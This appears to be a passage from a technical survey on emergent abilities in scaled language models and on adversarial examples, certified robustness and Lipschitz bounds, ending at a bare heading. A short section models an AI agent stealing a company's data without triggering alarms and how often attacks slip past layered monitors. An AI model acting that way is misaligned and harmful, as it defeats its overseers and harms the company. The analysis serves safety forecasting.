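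A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose that each token is right with probability p, that errors are independent, and that an answer of L tokens earns credit only if every token is right. The chance of earning credit is then p multiplied by itself L times, or pᴸ. For an answer of 50 tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answers correct | Wrong tokens per answer |
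|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 0.95 | 8% | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 0.05 |

Scoring only whole answers can make a model appear to jump from being unable to do a task to nearly always succeeding, even though the number of wrong tokens falls from the start.

Testing on too few questions makes the jump look sharper. A model that gets 0.5 per cent of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test about 60 per cent of the time, and researchers may conclude that it lacks the ability altogether. Comparing too few models has the same effect. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to only four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many weights as the next largest, so a lot of steady improvement could have happened between those two sizes.

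Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They warned that exact-match scoring can disguise gradual gains, and they found that on six tasks loss improved with model size even while scores stayed near chance. But they considered scoring an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also occur on tests where a model picks one option instead of writing a long answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, since a model gets no credit if it gives a wrong option even slightly more probability than the right one. That is true of each question, but the score on a whole exam jumps only if the answers to many questions change at about the same point. This happens when the margin between the right option and the strongest wrong one is nearly the same across those questions.

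### Changing the score and keeping the answers

In the first of three tests of their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues asked the GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then scored the same outputs in two ways. When a four- or five-digit answer had to be entirely correct, accuracy jumped at the largest model size. When they counted how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated extra test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

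Second, they surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, to see which scoring methods produced jumps. More than 92 per cent of the jumps that Wei had identified by hand occurred under two methods, exact match and multiple choice. These are two of the most common methods in the collection, so they would account for many of the jumps even if the choice of method made no difference, which weakens the evidence.

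In a more direct follow-up check, the researchers found that jumps LaMDA, a Google language model, appeared to make under multiple-choice scoring disappeared when they rescored the same tasks with the Brier score. This score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so a model gets some credit for moving closer to the correct answer.

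Third, they deliberately produced jumps in networks that work with images, where nobody had reported any. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild small photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of photographs rebuilt to within a strict error limit jumped. They got a similar jump with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified several in a row correctly.

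These experiments show that scoring can create a jump, and the first two make it likely that scoring created many of the published ones. They don't rule out other causes. Schaeffer and colleagues stated explicitly that they were not claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities. An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) made a less cautious claim in one of its headings, "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable".

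### Jumps that survive a finer score

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found cases where a continuous measure doesn't remove the jump, which suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same text and tested the checkpoints on 12 tasks. They compared performance with pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting its training text, rather than with model size.

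Du and colleagues found that performance on eight of twelve tasks improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four (two exams and two sets of maths problems), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. They rescored both exams using the probability of the right answer and the Brier score, but the threshold remained.

The Brier score improved before the models' loss fell to the threshold of 2.2, but until then it was no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25 per cent. The models may have become less confident in wrong answers, rather than making the hidden progress that Schaeffer and colleagues describe. A score can therefore improve smoothly without any progress on the task.

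Du and colleagues found that performance climbed gradually once loss fell below the threshold. A forecaster who had seen only models with higher losses still couldn't have predicted the climb by extrapolation, because those models showed no upward trend. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens, so it can't be compared with the losses OpenAI has published.

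More recent work found sharper changes within single training runs. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers released many checkpoints. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had started to repeat. The probability a model gave to the right number stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints, at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

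Probability is a continuous measure, but it can also make a steady fall in loss look like a sudden jump. If the loss on a token falls from 8 to 4, the token's probability rises only from 0.03 to 1.8 per cent. If the loss then falls to 0.5, the probability rises to 61 per cent.

Baherwani and colleagues have better evidence that something inside the models changed. A transformer has components called attention heads, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. The researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it, which recovered most of the missing performance. They also trained a small transformer on an artificial puzzle in which each part of the answer depends on three of 16 inputs. The loss itself stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply, each time because the model had learned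 which inputs one part of the answer depends on.

These models are tiny by current standards, with at most 410 million weights, and the tasks are simple. But the results are hard to explain by scoring alone.

### When identical training gives different results

Most graphs of performance against size show one model at each size, which is a problem if training the same model twice can give very different results. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

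In one experiment, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, they split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As model size increased, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

Suppose successful training runs score 95 per cent and failed ones 5 per cent. If the share of successful runs rises from 10 to 30, 60 and 90 per cent over four model sizes, the average score rises from 14 to 32, 59 and 86 per cent. The average rises smoothly, but each model scores either 95 or 5 per cent. A company that trains one model at each size will probably see a jump, and the size at which it appears depends partly on luck. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that one choice of seed gave a nearly straight line across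 sizes while another gave a sudden jump.

The addition models still formed two clusters when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer. They found the same split in a real language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which has half a billion weights. They replaced part of its final layers with random weights 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When 10 per cent of the mixture was MMLU, some copies scored near zero because they hadn't learned to give a valid answer, while others scored 25 per cent or more. The copies' losses on MMLU also formed separate groups.

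Their training losses, by contrast, formed a single smooth cluster. This may be the most worrying result for safety, because the measure developers watch most closely during training can fail to distinguish models that behave very differently on a particular task. In another experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two grammatical rules. Most of the larger of these models adopted the correct rule and scored 100 per cent on sentences where the two rules gave different answers, but some adopted the wrong rule and scored zero.

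Zhao and colleagues therefore disagree with both sides. The jumps are real, since an individual model either has the skill or doesn't, but there may be no critical size at which models gain it. They did find one abrupt change with size. Models with a single layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were. When the researchers fixed the width and added layers, highly successful runs suddenly appeared at three layers. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

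Baherwani and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Pythia, using ten seeds at each of five sizes. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue the repeated sequence. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, and larger models generally learned it earlier in training.

Researchers now mostly accept the scoring explanation for some jumps but not for others. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes this view and says it is an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model. Zhilin Zhao's book on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), adds another possibility, that the curve is smooth for every actual model but approaches a true step as models grow. Three or four points on a graph are not enough to distinguish these cases.

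### Smooth but still unpredictable

Schaeffer and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that appears both sharply and unpredictably. Some of the same researchers later found that a better scoring method may remove the sharpness without making the result predictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks.

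On a set of science questions, the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the right answer, out of everything it could write, closely tracked the computing power used to train it. The correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. That share fell to about 40 per cent when the right answer was compared only with the other options listed, as in a multiple-choice exam. The share was no higher for the Brier score, and lower still for accuracy.

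The probabilities of the wrong options change too. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 2 to 4 per cent, but raises that of the only wrong option from 1 to 5 per cent. The right answer's share of the two falls from 67 to 44 per cent, so the model now picks the wrong option even though its probability for the right answer improved. Predicting its exam score therefore also requires predicting the probability it will give each wrong option.

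In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often forecasts from pretraining loss would work. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39 per cent, improved along a smooth and predictable curve. Some of the rest showed breakthroughs. On others, performance got worse as models improved, rose and fell, was too noisy to show a trend, or had no trend.

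The pattern also depended on seemingly minor details. Performance on a test of common sense rose and fell in one research group's experiments but followed a smooth trend in another's, which used a different number of answer choices and models with a somewhat different design. For now, then, a smooth trend on one test is a poor reason to expect one on another. Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects, however, and they suggest that better techniques may make forecasts more reliable.

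### When only complete success matters

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's 2025 account of its safety strategy, questions whether the mirage argument is reassuring even where it is right. The paper argues that, for general abilities, people often care about the all-or-nothing result, and it isn't clear that they can predict it from a smoother measure. For example, a program that is 95 per cent correct may not run.

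The same applies to harm. Suppose that to steal a company's data, an AI agent must complete 50 steps without setting off an alarm. If its reliability per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, its chance of success rises from about 1 in 200 to 3 in 5. The company's security team would face a new kind of threat, even though the agent's error rate per step had fallen smoothly.

Safeguards can fail in the same way. If harm occurs only when three independent monitors all miss an attack, and each misses 1 per cent of attacks, one attack in a million gets through. If each monitor's miss rate rises fivefold, to 5 per cent, 125 in a million get through.

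The mirage argument still helps here, because a team that measured the agent's reliability per step could calculate when the whole attack would become likely to succeed. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent. An agent that averages 95 per cent per step could succeed in 95 per cent of attempts if its mistakes all fall in the same 5 per cent, or never succeed if every attempt contains at least one mistake. Assuming independence gives a success rate of 8 per cent.

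Real attackers can also try again and repair some mistakes. An agent with a 0.5 per cent chance of success has about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. When failed attempts have little consequence, the danger appears earlier and less abruptly than in a single-attempt test. The all-or-nothing score fits best when the first mistake exposes the attacker.

### Alignment has no agreed score

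An obvious alternative to marking a whole arithmetic answer right or wrong is to count the wrong digits, but there is no equally obvious way to give partial credit for honesty. A developer could record how often a model lies, how probable a particular lie is, or how serious people judge its lies to be. One of these measures can change without the others. For example, a particular lie can become a thousand times more probable and still be too rare to show up in a test.

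A sudden failure is easy to explain away afterwards, because with enough candidate measures someone can probably find one that rose smoothly beforehand. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls this hindsight bias, because researchers may identify the smooth measure only after seeing the jump in the result they cared about. The problem affects the search for progress measures, which are quantities that change steadily before a headline score jumps. It is also one reason researchers disagree about how suddenly emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training) appears.

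People's reactions may also have thresholds. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the best score may depend on human preferences, and knew of no research on whether human judgment changes abruptly. An employer might tolerate an assistant that exaggerates slightly more each month, then stop using it after one forged document. A measure that counted the forgery as another small step would be smooth but miss what mattered to the employer.

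Developers can avoid hindsight bias by choosing a measure and publishing a forecast before they train the next model. They could do this today for arithmetic, but for honesty they would first have to agree on what counts as a model becoming slightly less honest.

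## How a tiny change to an input flips the output

A finer score can turn some jumps into smooth curves, but adversarial examples mostly remain jumps because the network's probabilities change sharply along with its label. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered handwritten digits but kept them easy for a person to read. One network got 89.4 per cent of them wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

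### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would produce a different label. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, then a well-known image classifier, labelled a set of randomly chosen photographs as ostriches after such changes.

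Random changes did far less harm than changes tailored to the network. On handwritten digits, with brightness running from 0 to 1, tailored changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1, about 16 times as large, made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51 per cent of them correctly.

Szegedy and colleagues described what networks learn as "fairly discontinuous" and adversarial examples as rare pockets that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. But other networks also misclassified some of the altered images, including networks trained on entirely separate sets of digits, which suggests that the pockets are not accidents of a single training run.

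### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite explanation, that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. A linear function multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

No function is smoother, since the slope is the same everywhere. But consider what happens if every pixel value may shift by up to e. The score rises most if each value with a positive weight goes up by e and each value with a negative weight goes down by e. Every value then adds e times the size of its weight. If the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by

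e · m · n

If the shifts go up or down at random instead, most of the contributions cancel. The sum behaves like a random walk of n steps, each of size e·m, so it typically moves only about e·m·√n.

Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so n is 3,072. If each value shifts by 8 brightness levels out of 255, e is about 0.031. With weights of size 0.05, the worst pattern of shifts moves the score by about 4.8, and a random pattern moves it by about 0.09. The ratio between them is √n, or about 55. For the larger photographs that most image classifiers use, which have 150,528 values, the ratio is about 388.

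If the network's margin on a photograph is 1, the worst pattern can flip the label by shifting each pixel value by less than two brightness levels. A random pattern at the full eight levels would need 11.5 times its typical effect to flip the label, which has a chance of less than one in 10²⁸.

The Lipschitz constant of this function is only about 2.8, so the function isn't steep in any ordinary sense. The shift is invisible because each of the image's 3,072 values changes only slightly, but together these changes move the image a distance of 1.7. Multiplying 1.7 by 2.8 gives the same 4.8.

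Goodfellow and colleagues supported this explanation by attacking networks as if they were linear, with a single step in the direction given by the slope at the original image. This method needed little compute and fooled a wide variety of networks. It also worked on a linear classifier trained only to tell 3s from 7s. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent, so a model can have adversarial examples without depth or curvature.

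*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves that a small change to the input can flip the output of deeper networks before any training. These networks have random weights, a fixed number of layers, and ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The input is scaled to length √n, where n is the number of input values. The size of the output then neither grows nor shrinks with n, while the slope stays above some fixed value. With high probability, the slope barely changes as the input moves a fixed distance in the steepest direction, so that move is enough to change the output's sign. Because the input's length grows with n, this fixed distance becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of it.

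The attack works on these networks because they are locally smooth. If the slope changed unpredictably over short distances, the steepest direction at the starting point would be a poor guide to where the output changes sign. This smoothness can't protect a network unless the slope is also shallow compared with the margin. Bartlett and colleagues found that random networks with enough layers resist the attack, but only because their output is nearly the same for every input, which makes them useless as classifiers.

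They left open whether trained networks are vulnerable for the same reason, and there is evidence that linearity is only part of the reason. A ReLU network is made of many flat pieces joined at creases. According to *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), an adversarial image usually lies on a different piece from the original, and the path from one image to the other crosses more creases than a path in a random direction. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that attacks work better when they recompute the slope after each of many small steps, which would be unnecessary if the function were linear near the image. So linearity is enough to produce adversarial examples, but the bends in trained networks make the problem worse.

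### Why random testing misses them

A tester who adds random noise to images may conclude that a vulnerable network is safe. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call this the "paradox of apparent stability" in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*. They trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. The typical network classified about 96 per cent of new images correctly, but a small adversarial change could fool it on about 90 per cent of them.

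For each vulnerable image, Sutton and colleagues then tried 2,000 random changes, allowing these to be larger than the smallest adversarial change they had found:

| Maximum size of the random changes | Vulnerable images with any error in 2,000 tries |
|---|---|
| 2 times the adversarial change | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.6% |
| 10 times | 41% |

The gap was wider for larger photographs. On ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, an adversarial change could fool a standard network on 94 per cent of images. Random changes up to ten times as large caused an error on only 2.5 per cent of the vulnerable images tested.

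The geometry explains most of this. Picture a flat boundary between two labels at a distance ε from an image, and a random point inside a ball of radius δ around the image. The chance that the point lies across the boundary is at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

When δ is five times ε, about a third of random points lie across the boundary in three dimensions, but fewer than one in 10²⁷ do in 3,072 dimensions. With that many dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the shortest path to the boundary, so even a long random step moves the input very little towards it.

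Real networks fail under random noise more often than this formula predicts. Either their boundaries bend towards the image further out, or the attack missed closer errors. The formula explains why random testing finds so few errors, but it doesn't accurately predict how many.

The margin also contributes to the paradox. Sutton and colleagues showed that random noise would expose the weakness if typical images lay almost on the boundary, but such a classifier would be too unstable to be useful. A modest margin makes a network reliable under random noise, so testing with that noise doesn't reveal the vulnerability.

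*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) used an artificial task to measure all this exactly. A network had to classify points in 500 dimensions as lying on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet a search for errors found them at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

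These errors were on the sphere itself, so each was an input the network could have met in ordinary testing, though with a very small probability. They are counterexamples to some researchers' suggestion that adversarial examples arise only when an attacker leaves the kind of data the network was trained on. Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit, for any model on this task, on how far errors can be from typical points. At an error rate of one in 10 million, the nearest error is at most about 0.23 from a typical point.

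In another experiment, the researchers started a simpler network with weights that made no errors, then trained it as usual. Its average loss kept falling, but its worst-case loss rose rapidly, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. High dimensions don't make this inevitable, because the same kind of network learned the task perfectly when it started from ordinary weights and had an unlimited supply of fresh examples.

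Random noise is also a weak defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with added random noise as large as the adversarial changes, and the networks still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of adversarial digits. Adversarial training cut a similar network's error rate on such digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent.

### What errors in noise reveal

Noise is much more informative when it is strong enough to cause some errors. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) showed how to use the error rate under noise to estimate the distance to the nearest error.

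Their formula also starts from a flat boundary at a distance d from the image. The noise shifts every pixel value by a random amount that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part follows a bell curve with the same σ, however many pixels there are. An error occurs when it exceeds d. If Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, the error rate is Φ(−d/σ), and rearranging gives

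d = −σ Φ⁻¹(error rate)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, Φ⁻¹ is −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 away. The noise typically has length σ√n, which is about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 39 for an image with 150,528 values. For the larger image, the nearest error is about 170 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

The formula also shows why better average performance improves worst-case safety so little. If the error rate under the same noise falls from 1 per cent to one in a billion, the distance to the nearest error grows only from 0.23 to 0.60.

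Ford and colleagues checked the relation on several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most of the results were close to the line for a flat boundary, but individual images can be exceptions. The network classified 0.1 per cent of noisy copies of one panda photograph as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be 0.246 away, and an attack found one at 0.189. But when any wrong label counted, the attack found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the estimated distance.

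They also used a theorem that doesn't assume a flat boundary. It shows that, for a given error rate in noise, a flat boundary puts the typical noisy image as far from its nearest error as possible. To move errors beyond that limit, designers have to reduce the error rate in noise, as adversarial training did for CIFAR-10 networks. Training with noise also pushed the nearest errors further away in these experiments, though less than adversarial training did.

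This result gives the gradual view some support. Errors under heavy noise and errors under tiny adversarial changes come from the same region of inputs that the network gets wrong, so errors under noise can warn of adversarial ones. Testers get this warning only if they increase the noise until the network starts to fail and then calculate how close the nearest error must be. If they stop at noise that looks comparable to an adversarial change, they will see no errors.

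### How far a class region spreads

Salvatore and colleagues trace adversarial examples to the enormous variety of images that a network assigns to a class. They define the "perceptual manifold" for cats as every possible image to which the network gives a probability above 90 per cent of being a cat.

They sample the region by starting with an image of random static and adjusting its pixels step by step to raise the probability of "cat", keeping each value between 0 and 1. They stop once the probability passes 90 per cent. They repeat this from many random starting images and measure how many directions the samples vary in.

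Their main measure is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their separate directions of variation, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Samples that vary equally in ten directions and not at all in any other score 10. Uneven variation lowers the score. With a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in each of a hundred others, the score is about 4.

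For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95 per cent accuracy and no resistance to attack, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A different method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the ratio for a standard network's regions was above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

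The result also held for CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions instead of training on a fixed list of labels. Its regions were about as wide for a string of meaningless letters as for "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples from both looked like static.

A region that spreads in almost every direction is close to almost every image, so very near a photograph of a dog there is an image that the network labels "cat". Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which each region is an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from a handful to 3,072, the average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50.

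These figures describe spread, not dimensions in the strict sense. Any such region has all 3,072 dimensions, because a network's probabilities are continuous and every value in a "cat" image can move slightly without the probability dropping to 90 per cent. The static that the search starts from also affects the result. It already varies in every direction, and most of that variation remains if a small adjustment is enough to produce a confident "cat" label. The network still confidently labels the samples as cats, though a person would not.

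The theory predicts that networks with narrower regions should be more resistant to attack. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, ranging from one with no resistance to some of the most resistant available. As predicted, the more resistant networks had narrower regions, and those regions were further from random images. The pattern is more convincing because nobody had trained the networks to narrow their regions. It is still a correlation, and narrowing the regions directly and then measuring resistance would be a stronger test.

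Even the most resistant networks had a participation ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of real photographs, and most of their samples still looked like static to a person. In one of these networks, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable. These classes had the narrowest regions, with ratios between 80 and 140. But across the most resistant networks, the main directions of variation in the samples matched those in real photographs only slightly better than chance.

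### Where robust accuracy stands in 2026

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after a standard set of strong attacks, each limited to a stated amount of change per pixel value. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 networks from RobustBench, the main public leaderboard. The best CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 75.3 per cent against changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, about 18 percentage points below its 93.6 per cent accuracy on unaltered images.

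Resistant networks also tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel found that they scored on average about 8 points lower than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The best ordinary networks label 99.5 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Progress looks slow, since none of the CIFAR-10 networks in the analysis is newer than 2024.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the leading networks on ImageNet scores 79.7 per cent on unaltered images and 62.3 per cent under attack. Attacks on ImageNet are usually limited to changing each pixel by 4 brightness levels. The true figure under attack may be lower, because a better attack might find errors that the standard ones miss. Only a proof could rule out further errors within the limit.

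Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how a network handles larger changes, and a network can resist small changes without classifying images as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this by generating 1,008 images designed to make two resistant networks disagree. For instance, one network would label an image a lion and the other a race car, both with high confidence. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time, while the majority choice of other people matched them about 85 per cent of the time.

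Two networks label each image differently, so whichever label a person picks, exactly one of them agrees. The four networks therefore had to average 50 per cent, which makes that figure less bad than it sounds. The results are still informative, because no network did noticeably better than the others and people agreed so well with one another on images on which the networks disagreed.

A fairer comparison is with 17 other resistant networks, which Reznik and colleagues hadn't used to make the images. On average, these matched people's choices 67 per cent of the time, while people matched one another 81 per cent of the time. Shah had predicted that networks with richer training data would share human concepts. These networks learned from ordinary labelled photographs, so the result doesn't test that prediction directly. It does show that resistance to small changes isn't enough to make networks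 agree with people as often as people agree with one another.

### Harmless changes to a prompt

The arithmetic for images doesn't carry over directly to language models, because a word can't be adjusted by a small amount the way a pixel can be shifted by 8 brightness levels. Salvatore and colleagues think that, for any given word, a vast number of gibberish sequences would probably lead a language model to predict it next, but they haven't measured this. Researchers know more about a milder kind of sensitivity, in which layout changes that don't alter the meaning for a reader affect how well a model performs.

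In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues measured how a prompt's formatting affects a language model's accuracy in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They kept the questions the same and varied details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after words like "Question" and "Answer". With the 13-billion-weight version of Meta's language model LLaMA-2, accuracy on the same task differed by up to 76 percentage points between layouts. The typical gap was about 7.5 points. Using larger models or adding worked examples to the prompt didn't eliminate these gaps.

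Accuracy also followed no obvious trend as the layout changed. When Sclar and colleagues altered one detail of a layout and then another, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in only about a third of cases, which is what chance would produce. A developer who tests two similar layouts therefore learns little about how another will perform. Unlike an adversarial example, such a failure needs no attacker, because an ordinary user may choose a bad layout by accident.

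Later work suggests that much of the effect comes from rigid scoring methods that reject correct answers in unexpected wording. If one layout leads a model to write "Paris" and another leads it to write "the French capital", a program that accepts only "Paris" will mark the second answer wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact? Rethinking Prompt Sensitivity in Evaluating LLMs* (2025), Andong Hua and colleagues tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. When they had a language model judge the meaning of the answers instead, the differences between prompts shrank substantially.

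## What smoothness can be guaranteed

Engineers can make a network smoother without proving anything about it. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, started with an ImageNet network that labelled 84 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, but none once an attacker could shift each pixel value by 4 brightness levels. They trained it further with a penalty on steepness, measured only at ordinary photographs. Accuracy under attack rose to 52 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for adversarial training, which took more computation. But a gentle slope at a photograph doesn't limit the slope nearby, so a better attack might still lower that accuracy.

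A certificate removes that doubt for a particular input by giving a certified radius, a distance within which the label provably can't change. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. *LiST* (2026) explains that the true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, because proofs can miss safe images and attacks can miss errors.

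Certified accuracy is sometimes close to accuracy under attack. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists a CIFAR-10 network with 35.3 per cent certified accuracy against changes of up to 8 brightness levels and 35.7 per cent accuracy under attack. Its worst-case accuracy is therefore known to within 0.4 percentage points, but it labels only 52 per cent of unaltered images correctly. The top result on the public leaderboard at the same limit is 75.3 per cent, but it was measured only with attacks and is not guaranteed.

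### Dividing the margin by the steepness

The simplest certificate requires only an upper limit L on the Lipschitz constant of the network's whole list of scores. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the formula for ordinary straight-line distance:

certified radius = margin / (√2 · L)

The √2 is there because the winning score can fall while its rival rises. If the list of scores moves a distance of 1, each of the two can move by about 0.71, which narrows the gap between them by about 1.41. The factor is 2 if distance is measured as the largest change in any single score.

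A large margin guarantees little by itself. Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one whose Lipschitz constant was at most 1, using the same CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network's margin was 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. The smoother network's margin was only 0.34, yet its classification was guaranteed to stay the same for any change smaller than about 0.24.

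A small Lipschitz constant guarantees little by itself. Dividing all of a network's scores by 1,000 makes it 1,000 times less steep but also makes every margin 1,000 times smaller, so the guaranteed radius stays the same. Designers therefore have to limit the steepness and then train the network to produce large margins within that limit.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a trained network is NP-hard, so no known method stays practical for every network as size grows. The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound that is easy to compute but loose. For the ten doubling layers described earlier, this product is 1,024, so a margin of 10 gives a certified radius of only 0.007.

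Newhouse and Hess found evidence that a tighter limit makes failure more gradual. They trained two small networks that each labelled about 45 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, one with a proven limit of 15.2 and the other with a limit of about 7,619. As attacks grew larger, the first network's accuracy and confidence declined slowly, while the second's confidence started higher and dropped sharply.

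### Why transformers are harder

A standard transformer may have no limit on how much its output can change relative to a change in its input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

Attention compares tokens by multiplying their numbers together, and the results set how much each token contributes to the output. If one token's numbers are all zero, every product is zero and all tokens contribute equally. Moving that token slightly away from zero makes some tokens count more than others, which shifts the output at a rate that grows with the variance of the other tokens. If those tokens are ten times as far apart, their variance and the rate are both a hundred times as large.

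Smoothness is easier to guarantee for real inputs because their magnitude is limited. Castin, Ablin and Peyré showed in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that on any bounded set of inputs, the Lipschitz constant of a single attention layer grows at most with the square root of the number of tokens, so going from 100 tokens to 10,000 raises the upper bound tenfold. In *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*, Havens, Araujo and colleagues obtained usable robustness certificates for image transformers by bounding attention's sensitivity near each input instead of everywhere.

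Newhouse and Hess changed the transformer's design so that there was a finite limit on how much it could stretch distances throughout training. A transformer normally adds each layer's output to its input. Even if the layer itself never stretches distances, the sum can double them, so twelve such layers can multiply a distance by 4,096. Newhouse and Hess replaced the sum with a weighted average, which avoids the doubling, and rescaled the products inside attention.

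This worked well for a transformer with about 2 million weights that learned to continue Shakespeare's text. With a limit below 2, it reached a lower loss than a published baseline, though that baseline may not have been well tuned. On internet text, a larger model matched an ordinary one only with the limit of 10²⁶⁴ described earlier, which probably far overstates the steepness. The largest number inside this model on a big batch of text was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

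Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design for images. Some designers drop attention but keep other features of transformers. *LipShiFT* (2025), for example, replaces attention with an operation that shifts information between neighbouring parts of the image.

### A vote among noisy copies

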